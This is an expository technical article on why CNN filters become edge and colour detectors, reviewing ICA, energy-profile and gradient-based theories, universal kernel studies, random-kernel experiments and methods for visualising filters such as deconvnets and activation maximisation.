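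Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached the same kind of filter by requiring the outputs to be statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Two wave-shaped filters can have uncorrelated outputs and still tend to give large responses, positive or negative, to the same patches, because an edge activates both. Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 greyscale patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four natural scenes, using independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the outputs as independent as possible. Most of the resulting filters were localized and oriented.

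Bell and Sejnowski also showed that many different sets of filters remove all correlation between the outputs. The principal components are waves that fill the patch, while the filters in another set are tiny spots, each centred on one pixel. The ICA filters lie between these extremes. They concluded that pairwise correlations cannot predict localized edge detectors without some further constraint.

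*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) notes that ICA on patches of natural images yields filters similar to those in the first layer of a deep CNN. This suggests that statistical structure beyond pairwise correlations shapes the CNN's filters too. But the CNN's training loss has no term for sparsity or independence, so the statistics of photographs must affect the filters in some other way.

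### The energy profile of a first layer

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, looked for this route by comparing whole first layers. Matching individual filters is awkward, because two networks may have different numbers of filters or have them in a different order. Chowers and Weiss instead measured how sensitive the filters of a layer are, taken together, to each principal component of the image patches. For K filters w₁, …, w_K and a component uᵢ, they define the energy eᵢ by

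eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

The energy profile lists these values for all components. For patches of two neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar brightness, the first component is the sum (1, 1)/√2 and the second is the difference (−1, 1)/√2. The filters (−1, 1) and (−2, 1) both fitted the step signal in the earlier example. Their dot products with the first component are 0 and −0.71, and with the second they are 1.41 and 2.12. Averaging the squares for each component gives 0.25 and 3.25, and taking square roots gives a profile of about (0.5, 1.8). These filters are more sensitive to a difference in brightness between the two pixels than to their overall brightness.

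A patch of three by three pixels in three colours has 27 components. For photographs, the order of the components roughly follows spatial frequency, from smooth shading (low) to alternation between neighbouring pixels (high). Random starting weights have a roughly flat profile across these components. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at both ends.

Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by their correlation, which ignores overall scale. Their main network was VGG11, a plain stack of layers, and they compared it with ResNet18, a residual network. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

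| Networks compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 with different seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 with first layers of different widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 trained on true and on random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 after training and at the start | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The first layer moves far from its random start, and its profile takes much the same shape on all three datasets and in networks trained on ImageNet.

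### Random labels and frozen filters

A natural explanation for this consistency is that middle frequencies may be the most useful for recognizing objects. High frequencies in a photograph often contain noise, and low frequencies depend heavily on the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to middle frequencies.

Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation by training VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. If recognition required the usual profile, these networks should have done worse than networks with trained first layers. The gap in loss and accuracy shrank with depth and almost vanished in the deeper networks, on both training and validation images. Evidently the later layers can compensate, which is plausible because 64 random filters applied to the 27 numbers in a patch generally preserve all the information in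 it until the non-linear function acts.

In another test, they assigned the training labels at random. A large enough network can still memorize such labels, but no kind of filter is especially suited to recognizing classes whose images have nothing in common. Yet the profile was almost the same as with the true labels, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, so the filters' usefulness for recognition cannot explain it.

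Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already proved part of this for normally distributed inputs. Reversing the sign of one principal component in every patch does not change the distributions of the patches, the random labels or the starting weights, so the distribution of trained filters must stay the same too. But the reversal changes the sign of any correlation between the filters' weights along this component and along another one, so that correlation must be zero. The filters therefore vary along the same principal components as the image patches. The proof does not determine how much they vary along each one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they found that this amount first rises and then falls as the variance of the patches along the component increases, for both real and random labels.

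Maennel and colleagues also trained networks on randomly labelled images, rescaled the weights to their original size, and then trained the networks on new images. In many set-ups, these networks learned faster than networks that started from scratch. In a simple CNN, the researchers obtained almost all of this gain by drawing new random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones. So the first layer's sensitivities can help training, even though a deep network can reach the same accuracy without them.

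### A formula for linear networks

To find out what sets the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve. It has one layer of filters and no non-linear function, and its output is the sum of the filters' average responses over all positions. Because the network is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the pixel values in the image's average patch, so training it with a squared-error loss amounts to least squares by gradient descent.

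The calculation treats each principal component separately. Let a be the average filter's weight along one component, λ the typical size (root mean square) of that component in the training patches, and b the average product of the component and the label. Leaving out constant factors, each update changes a to

a − η(λ²a − b)

Starting from a = 0, this gives after t updates

a = b × (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ²

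So far the labels still matter, through b. Chowers and Weiss assume that the labels have no correlation with any single component. In a finite dataset, b is then only a chance correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ. Substituting λ for b gives

sensitivity ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ

The result depends on the size of each component, the step size and the number of updates, but no longer on the labels. The derivation also assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, that there are very many patches, and that the starting weights are small.

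With a step size of 0.005 and components of size 10, 1 and 0.1, the formula gives these sensitivities:

| Updates | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.93 |
| limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

After one update, the largest component dominates because the gradient is largest in its direction. But it needs only a small weight to have its full effect on the output, so its sensitivity soon stops growing at 0.10. The middle component takes hundreds of updates to reach its own limit, and the smallest takes tens of thousands. After 1,000 updates, sensitivity therefore peaks at the middle component. In photographs, the large components are the low spatial frequencies and the small ones are the high frequencies, so the peak falls at middle frequencies,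 as Chowers and Weiss measured in real networks.

In the limit, sensitivity is proportional to 1/λ. Multiplying each component's size by its sensitivity gives 10 × 0.1 = 1, 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, so every component contributes equally to the filters' outputs. This is called whitening, after white light, which contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other because low frequencies dominate, so equalizing the frequencies also removes the correlation between outputs at different positions. After 1,000 updates, the three contributions are 1, 0.99 and 0.05, so the filters have whitened the two larger components but not the smallest.

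The formula may also account for the colour detectors, although Chowers and Weiss do not make this argument. Their patches include all three colour channels, and in most photographs red, green and blue rise and fall together, so overall brightness is a larger component than differences between colours. Partial whitening would raise the sensitivity to smooth colour differences relative to brightness. Fine stripes of contrasting colour are even rarer, so their components would be among the last to grow. Training would therefore produce blobs of colour more readily than fine coloured stripes.

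### How well the formula fits real networks

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with the profiles of non-linear networks trained on the usual classification loss. The correlation was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. It averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet models and ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 on tasks with only two CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and frogs. Random starting weights gave a correlation of about 0.1. Chowers and Weiss report similarly good fits for ResNets.

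These figures are slightly inflated because Chowers and Weiss fixed the step size and searched for the number of updates that gave the best match, so the position of the peak is fitted rather than predicted.

The theorem's assumptions hold only in part. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between labels and components in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and it was close to zero throughout, plausibly because it is hard to tell what a photograph shows from a three-by-three patch of fur or sky. But they also found that pixels ten positions apart still have a correlation above 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that different patches are uncorrelated. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the fit to real networks, which is an empirical finding.

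The same measurements confirm that trained filters partially whiten the images. Trained filters reduce the correlation at ten pixels to around 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero. Random filters leave it almost unchanged.

Chowers and Weiss also ran two experiments that are more persuasive than the fits, because they changed the data and checked whether the profile changed as the theory predicts. In the first, they enlarged one component in every patch. The profile of VGG11 changed, and the formula still matched it when they enlarged the corresponding λ. In the second, they made the CIFAR-10 labels depend on the patches by ranking the images by their energy in one component and dividing the ranking into ten equal classes. With the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to about zero. So the task can shape the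 first layer, but only when the labels depend on statistics of small patches, which ordinary object classes hardly do.

### Shape and orientation

Two sets of filters with the same energy profile can detect different things. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) each measure the brightness of one pixel, while (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2 measure the total brightness of two pixels and the edge between them. Both pairs have the profile (0.71, 0.71). Any rotation of a set of filters (an orthogonal mixing of their weights) leaves the profile unchanged. The profile records how sensitive the layer is at each frequency, but not where a filter's stripes lie within the patch, whether they fade towards its border, or how many filters detect each orientation.

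The linear model cannot provide this information either. In the proof, every filter has the same gradient, so training adds the same pattern to all of them. If the starting weights are small, the filters would end up nearly identical, but AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are clearly different from one another.

The noise images of Olshausen and Field have the same principal components as photographs, with the same sizes, so the formula predicts the same energy profile for a network trained on them, even though they contain no edges. Chowers and Weiss therefore explain why trained filters favour intermediate frequencies, but not why they take the form of localized edges. Sparse coding and ICA do produce localized edge filters from photographs, and *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* proposes ICA as a simplified model of what a CNN learns. It analyses how many examples ICA needs, both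 with its most popular algorithm and with the stochastic gradient descent used to train neural networks. But ICA explicitly optimizes for independence, so this analysis does not prove that training on a classification loss must find edges.

### What the first layer reveals about a decision

The evidence from Chowers and Weiss suggests that image statistics and gradient descent shape the first layer more than the classification task does. A network that has learned to recognize animals and vehicles has almost the same energy profile as one that has memorized meaningless labels for the same images. Someone who saw only the profile could not tell whether a network had learned to recognize anything. They also could not distinguish networks trained from different random seeds, although those networks classify some images differently.

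The individual filters contain more detail than the profile, but they still explain little about a decision. A filter for vertical edges responds to the side of a kettle, a teapot or a door frame. The weights in later layers determine whether that response counts for "kettle", against it or not at all, and these weights can adapt to very different first layers. The deep VGG networks with frozen random filters learned no edge detectors in the first layer, yet they classified CIFAR-10 about as well as the others.

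## Can the filters of deeper layers be predicted as well?

A first-layer filter has three input channels, while a filter in a later layer may have 64 or several hundred. A three-by-three filter has a separate three-by-three grid of weights, called a spatial kernel, for each channel. Each kernel determines how the filter compares neighbouring positions within its channel. The relative magnitudes and signs of the kernels determine how the filter combines the channels, which researchers call channel mixing.

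The formula of Chowers and Weiss starts from the principal components of image patches, which anyone can compute before training. This isn't possible for the fifth layer, because its input is the fourth layer's output channels, which are also learned during training. A theory of deeper filters has to describe how each layer depends on the output of the layers below it.

### A rule that connects filters with gradients

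Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, proposed one rule for all convolutional layers, the Convolutional Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is an assumed form that one then checks.) Let W be a matrix with one filter of the layer in each row, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to one patch of the layer's input. After training,

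WᵀW ∝ Σ ggᵀ

where the sum runs over all training images and all patches. The left side is the covariance of the filters, up to a constant factor and without subtracting the mean. For the two filters (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), it is a table with the rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2), whose strongest direction is about (−0.85, 0.53), a difference between neighbouring pixels. The right side, divided by the number of terms, is the average gradient outer product. It is large in the directions along which a small change to a patch would change the output most. According to the rule, these are also the directions that the layer's filters detect most strongly.

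Some of this agreement is automatic. By the chain rule, g equals Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the filters' outputs, so a pattern that no filter detects cannot appear on the right side either. But Beaglehole and colleagues found that the two sides agree less well in untrained networks with random weights than in trained ones, so training must contribute.

They tested the rule on AlexNet and on all the VGG and ResNet models that a standard software library supplies pretrained on ImageNet. The correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.9 for every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most other cases. In the ResNets, they checked only the first layer of each block to save computation. The filter covariances had also moved far from their starting values. In smaller networks trained on ten other datasets, larger patches lowered the agreement slightly, and max pooling,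 which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, raised it.

The rule relates two properties of a trained network. By itself, it cannot predict filters before training, because the gradients on its right side come from the trained network.

Beaglehole and colleagues also proved the rule for one step of gradient descent, under strong assumptions. All the layer's weights start at zero, the loss is the squared error, and the step uses the whole dataset. The rest of the network must output zero when the layer does, and its output must depend on every position at the same non-zero rate. The first step then makes each filter a multiple of a single pattern,

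s = Σ y v

the sum of all patches v, each multiplied by its image's label y. The gradients are multiples of s as well, so both sides of the rule are proportional to ssᵀ. The proof can also be applied to a deeper layer, with that layer's inputs in place of pixels. It covers only the moment when all filters in a layer share one pattern, however, and a useful layer needs filters that differ. For fully trained networks, the evidence for the rule is the measured correlations.

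### Edge detectors without a trained network

The same researchers ran a more persuasive experiment, in which they used the rule to learn features without a network. They started from kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. (The "kernel" here is the similarity function, not a spatial kernel.) For a fixed similarity function, fitting the model is a convex problem, like least squares. They fitted the model, computed the average gradient outer product over patches, used this matrix to reweight the patches inside the similarity function, and fitted the model again.

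On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of the matrix resembled edge detectors, and many looked like Gabor filters at different orientations. The matrix also detected edges when the researchers applied it to ImageNet photographs, which are much larger and show different things. They obtained similar filters from CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. One of their similarity functions comes from the theory of infinitely wide CNNs, but the other is a general-purpose function of distance, so edge detectors do not depend on the details of a network.

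The learned features did not always help much. On SVHN, they raised accuracy from 81.4% to 85.0%, and a version that learns features in several layers reached 87.3%, compared with 84.5% for a CNN with three convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, they raised accuracy from 67.7% to 68.0%, and on CIFAR-100 they did not raise it.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors come from the task and not from the architecture. Their experiment supports ruling out the architecture, but it can't establish that the task is the source, because every model learned from real photographs with true labels. The random-label tests on first layers suggest that the edge detectors come from the photographs.

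### Directions that the labels select

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, try to derive a layer's features without training the network first. Their method needs only the numbers z that enter the layer and the labels y, which they shift to have an average of zero. From these they form the matrix

C = (1/n) Σ y zzᵀ

where the sum runs over the n training examples. In a convolutional layer, the average also runs over all positions. The layer then keeps the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

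A small example shows the effect of the labels. Suppose images labelled +1 contain the patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while images labelled −1 contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Principal component analysis finds no preferred direction in the ordinary covariance of these four patches. Weighting each patch's contribution to the covariance by its label gives a matrix C with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvectors are the difference (−1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and the sum (1, 1), with eigenvalue −1. A filter for the difference responds strongly, with either sign, to patches of the first class and not at all to those of the second, and a filter for the sum does the reverse.

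The link to gradient descent holds in a special regime. All weights start out very small, and those of each layer are much smaller than those of the layer below. Training uses the squared error, proceeds one layer at a time and lasts only a short while. In this regime, each update changes a filter w by approximately

η(c₀u + c₁Cw)

where u is the average of y times z, and c₀ and c₁ are random numbers that depend on the starting weights. The first term adds the same pattern to every filter, in differing amounts. The second makes the part of w along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grow like e^(c₁λt). By the time c₁t reaches 4, a part with eigenvalue 1 has grown 55-fold and a part with eigenvalue 0.5 only sevenfold. Where c₁ is negative, the parts with negative eigenvalues grow instead, which is why only the absolute value counts.

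Neural Low-Degree Filtering replaces this growth with a step that keeps the leading eigenvectors and discards the rest. It then passes the result through random weights and a non-linear function, and repeats the procedure on the output. The last layer is a simple classifier. The method does not use backpropagation.

The repetition matters because a pattern that is complicated in terms of pixels may be a simple correlation in terms of first-layer features. Dandi and colleagues built an artificial task with two such levels. With d input numbers, a method whose similarity function is fixed in advance needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn anything, while their method needs somewhat more than d^2.5. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 100 that is roughly 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

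Neural Low-Degree Filtering was compared with gradient descent on real images from CIFAR-10, reduced to two classes, animals and vehicles. With few training images, or early in training, its test error was no higher than gradient descent's. With more data and more steps, gradient descent had the lower error. Applied directly to pixels, the method recovered a colour-sensitive filter first and then small contrast and edge filters. One feature responded to edges in general at the first level and only to more structured patterns at later ones.

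Chance correlations between features and labels shrink as the dataset grows, so Dandi and colleagues could also use the method to predict how many images each eigenvector needs before it stands out from the noise. In a fully connected version on the same task, the eigenvectors settled at sample sizes close to those predicted.

This comes closer than the gradient rule to predicting deeper filters, since it doesn't require a trained network. Dandi and colleagues compared the features it predicts with those of a four-layer network during gradient descent. When they trained the layers one after another, each layer moved towards the predicted features during its own phase. When they trained all layers together, as engineers normally do, these distinct steps disappeared. So far, the theory covers only the early phase of training and leaves out the corrections that later layers send back to earlier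 ones.

### The same few spatial patterns at every depth

Other researchers have examined the weights of many trained networks instead of working from theory. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected 1,464,797,156 three-by-three kernels from 647 trained models, which cover 11 tasks and 71 datasets ranging from everyday photographs to medical scans. It rescaled each kernel by its largest weight and computed the principal components of the collection. Nine components can build any three-by-three kernel, so it is more informative to measure how often trained kernels use each one. The components were much alike across tasks and types of image, with a few exceptions, such as networks trained to tell generated images from real ones. The distributions of kernels along these components were also fairly similar.

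Most of the differences that Gavrikov and Keuper found came from degenerate layers, in which many kernels are close to zero or repeat one pattern. Such layers were common in networks too large for their task. Retraining a small residual network with a new random seed gave almost the same distribution of kernels. The regularity is imperfect, because the most specialized kernels lie in the last layers.

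Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained VGG-11 on ImageNet with kernels of 3, 5 and 7 pixels a side and computed the main directions of variation among each layer's spatial kernels. The same few patterns appeared in every layer from the second on, at every kernel size. They also appeared with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and were only slightly distorted when the ImageNet labels were random.

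The strongest version of this claim concerns depthwise-separable networks, which handle spatial patterns and channel mixing in separate steps. Each channel first passes through its own spatial kernel, and a one-by-one (pointwise) convolution then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position. Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of these spatial kernels and proposed the master key filters hypothesis, that the kernels tend towards one small universal set whatever the dataset, architecture or depth.

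*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes how the team found the set. A small network compressed each seven-by-seven kernel to a single number, and the team took candidate kernels from points along this number line. They replaced every kernel of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern CNN, with a linear transformation of the nearest candidate, then repeatedly removed the candidate that mattered least for accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet held steady until eight were left.

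Four of the eight filters compute differences between neighbouring positions, one each for up, down, left and right, and are slightly blurred versions of the two-weight filter (−1, 1). Two more are centred horizontal and vertical edge detectors, one sharpens, and one blurs. Lindeberg and colleagues then wrote formulas for all eight using differences of a smoothed image, a form that earlier theorists had derived from general requirements on a visual system. A network with these eight idealized filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with freely learned filters.

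The exact number eight comes from a search on a single model. But *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) had already reported blur-like kernels in the downsampling layers of several other depthwise-separable families, including MobileNet and EfficientNet. It also used a fixed set of six edge kernels and two blur kernels.

### Learning with random spatial kernels

If trained kernels are so alike, training them may be unnecessary. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) left all spatial kernels at their random starting values, not just those in the first layer, and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, four architectures lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, most networks lost 3.2 to 8.2 points, and ResNet-18 lost 35.3.

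The networks with small losses all have pointwise convolutions after their spatial ones. A weighted sum of the outputs of several kernels equals the output of a single kernel that is the same weighted sum of those kernels. For example, neither (1, 2) nor (2, 1) detects edges, but subtracting the second from the first gives (−1, 1), which does. With enough random kernels, the trained pointwise weights can produce any required kernel. In real networks, the equivalence is only approximate because a non-linear function usually acts between the spatial and pointwise convolutions.

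To remove this complication, Gavrikov and Keuper built a 20-layer residual network with nothing between the two steps and 128 times as many spatial kernels. The table gives its accuracy on test images, averaged over four runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Added mixing, random kernels | Added mixing, trained kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.60% | 91.89% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.84% | 61.31% | 59.44% |
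| Fashion-MNIST | 93.65% | 93.65% | 93.44% |

Networks with random kernels did as well as fully trained ones or slightly better, by margins close to the variation between runs. On ImageNet, a similar network with random kernels did not quite match the fully trained one. Training the kernels helps more when the kernels are larger.

Spatial patterns may still matter. When Gavrikov and Keuper multiplied out the combined kernels of the first layer, these became less random as the number of kernels grew, and ended up slightly less random than those of the ordinary network. Training had built structured kernels through the mixing weights. Guth and Ménard's test separates the effect of the spatial kernels from that of the mixing more clearly. They fixed the spatial kernels to five of their universal patterns and the negatives of those five, and put the non-linear function directly after them, so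 that the mixing could not combine them into new kernels. This network still recovered most of the original accuracy.

### Where the labels leave their mark

Spatial patterns that a designer can fix in advance cannot contain much information about a particular task. Most of that information must be in the channel mixing, which also has most of the weights. In a depthwise-separable layer with 768 channels and seven-by-seven kernels, the spatial kernels have 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights, and a pointwise convolution that outputs 768 channels has 768 × 768 = 589,824.

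Comparing the mixing of two networks is difficult because the order of the channels in each is arbitrary. Guth and Ménard first rotated the channels of one network to match the responses of the other as closely as possible, then compared the covariances of the mixing weights. They scaled the similarity so that 0 is what a random rotation would give and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar mixing in the early layers, but the similarity decreased with depth. It was only about 0.2 between networks trained on true labels and on random labels, so the labels greatly change the mixing, although they hardly affect the spatial patterns.

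This helps to reconcile the two theories, in which filters depend on labels, with Chowers and Weiss's finding that the first layer's energy profile is nearly the same for true and random labels. The profile covers a single layer and does not record which principal components occur together in the same filter. For example, the filters (−1, 1) and (−2, 1) have the same profile as a larger set that adds a second copy of (−1, 1) and the mirror image (−1, 2), although the first set favours the left-hand pixel and the larger set treats both pixels alike. The filter covariance, which the gradient rule describes, distinguishes the two sets. Maennel and colleagues' proof shows that random labels on normally distributed inputs must produce the kind of set that treats both sides alike, whereas true labels need not.

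C also does not vanish when the labels are random. As in the formula of Chowers and Weiss, chance correlations remain, and the image statistics determine which directions stand out. With true labels, Neural Low-Degree Filtering can use even a weak correlation if there is enough data for it to exceed the noise. The labels may therefore influence which features a network finds even when their effect is too small to alter the profile.

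A picture of a single spatial kernel doesn't show how a filter combines its input channels. The kernel (−1, 1) marks an edge when its input channel measures brightness. If the channel responds to fur, the same kernel marks the border of a furry region. A filter in a deep layer may add up hundreds of such responses from different channels, so even someone who knew in advance that all its kernels would come from a set of eight would not know what the filter detects.

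## How are filters visualised, and what do the pictures show?

Researchers can draw only first-layer weights as pictures, so they need other ways to show what later filters detect. In one early method, Lee and colleagues took pictures of the first-layer filters most strongly connected to a second-layer unit, multiplied each picture by its connection weight, and added them up. For a network trained on natural images, the sums tended to look like corners. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues object in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that this method leaves out the weaker connections and the non-linear functions between layers. Most later methods instead look for images that make the unit respond strongly.

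### Images that strongly activate a unit

The simplest method is to search a collection of images. The formula in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) is

x′ = argmax φ(x) · eᵢ, over all x in the collection

where φ(x) is the list of responses in one layer and eᵢ picks out the response of unit i. Among handwritten digits, for example, the images that most activated one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a rounded stroke at the bottom.

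In a convolutional layer, each response depends only on a region of the image, called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, this region is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. Researchers often crop images to these regions and display the patches.

The patches are real, so the unit does respond to them, but it is harder to tell what they have in common. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. The unit may be detecting the bird or the branch, and the collection may not include an image that would distinguish the two, such as a branch without a bird. Researchers commonly look at the nine images that produce the strongest response, but all nine may show just one of several things that the unit detects.

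### Running the network in reverse

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked for the part of each patch that caused the response. They trained a CNN much like AlexNet on ImageNet and attached a deconvolutional network (deconvnet) to it, which applies the CNN's operations in reverse order:

1. Run an image through the CNN and record the position of every response that max pooling keeps. These records are called switches.
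2. Choose one response of the unit and set all other responses in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position, with zeros around it.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, to get a pattern in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pattern consists of pixels.

For example, if max pooling in pairs reduces the responses (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4), step 3 expands them to (0, 0.9, 0, 0.4).

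Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of each feature map, and showed a random selection of the maps beside the original patches. The second layer's pictures showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. The third layer's showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text. The fourth layer's were more specific to certain classes, with dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth layer's showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. For one map in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in the background of each.

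The pictures also revealed two flaws in the original AlexNet. Its first-layer filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. These filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, so they can distinguish a much wider range of frequencies than the three-by-three patches for which Chowers and Weiss found a peak at middle frequencies. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a filter moves in steps too large to capture fine detail. AlexNet's first-layer filters move four pixels at a time. If stripes repeat every five pixels, a filter at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 is 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 pixels into the stripe pattern, so the stripes appear in its outputs to repeat every 20 pixels.

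Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the step to two pixels, which is small enough to record such stripes correctly. The new network's five highest-scoring labels missed the correct one for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet. Its top label was wrong for 38.4%, compared with 40.5%. The improvement may not be due to these two changes alone, because the new network also had dense connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet's are sparse.

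A deconvnet picture depends on the input image as well as the unit. The max-pooling switches come from one image, so the reconstruction resembles part of that image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a CNN without max pooling, and therefore without switches, for which the method did not produce sharp, recognizable structure in higher layers. Much of the sharpness in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures may therefore come from the input photographs.

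*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient, the rate at which the unit's response changes with each pixel. The two calculations differ only at the function that replaces negative values with zero. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, blocks the signal where the forward response was not positive, while the deconvnet blocks it where the backward signal is negative. Such gradients can also be used to create an image from scratch and, as a later section discusses, to explain a single prediction.

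### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, activation maximisation, in 2009. They looked for the image x that maximizes a unit's response h(x) among all images with the same norm ρ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values):

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

For a first-layer unit, the solution is proportional to the filter itself. For a higher unit there is no such formula, and the search goes step by step:

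1. Keep the trained weights fixed and choose a unit.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and use backpropagation to compute ∇h(x), the rate at which the response changes with each pixel.
4. Change the image by x ← x + η∇h(x), where η is the step size.
5. Rescale the image to norm ρ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the response hardly increases any more.

For example, the filter (−1, 1) has a response of 0.2 to the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the response is always (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.5, the first update gives (0.1, 1.3). Rescaling this to norm 1 gives (0.08, 1.00), which has a response of 0.92. The next update, after rescaling, gives (−0.27, 0.96) and a response of 1.23. The image then approaches (−0.71, 0.71), which is the filter scaled to norm 1 and has a response of 1.41. Without the rescaling in step 5, the pixel values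 would grow without limit.

Erhan and colleagues applied the procedure to units in the second and third layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same picture. The networks were small, had learned without labels, and were not CNNs.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to a CNN trained on ImageNet. They maximized the score S_c of a class c and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

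maximize S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

Simonyan and colleagues started with an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. They maximized the class score rather than the probability because the probability, which is computed from all the scores, can rise just because the scores for other classes fall. If "kettle" and "teapot" both have a score of 2 and all other classes have negligible probabilities, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the score for "teapot" to −3 raises the probability of "kettle" to 99.3%, although the score for "kettle" hasn't changed. When they tried maximizing the probability, the pictures were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization*, but they mention another possible cause, that the probability may be harder to optimize.

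### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

Without further constraints, gradient ascent on a large CNN usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activates the unit being visualised. Olah and colleagues compare these patterns to an optical illusion. They do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspect that pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time play an important part.

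Suppose a filter of width three moves along a row of pixels two at a time, so that its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 each lie in one. If every weight is 1 and the unit's response changes at rate 1 with each of the filter's outputs, the backward pass gives pixels 2 to 6 the gradients 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. This is the finest stripe pattern a row of pixels can have. It comes from the spacing of the windows, not from the filter or the image, and each update adds a little of it to the picture.

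Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point to a more general cause, which is that networks are sensitive to small high-frequency changes. People exploit this sensitivity in adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them. Activation maximisation finds high-frequency patterns because its objective rewards only the unit's response. The unit does respond to this noise, but photographs rarely contain it.

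### What the common constraints do

Penalties count against some images more than others. The penalty on the norm limits overall contrast but does not favour smooth images. The rows (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the same norm, although the second alternates at every pixel. Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, gives a penalty of 2 for the first row and 6 for the second. Blurring the image after every update works in much the same way. Olah and colleagues point out that both methods also discourage real edges, because these are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

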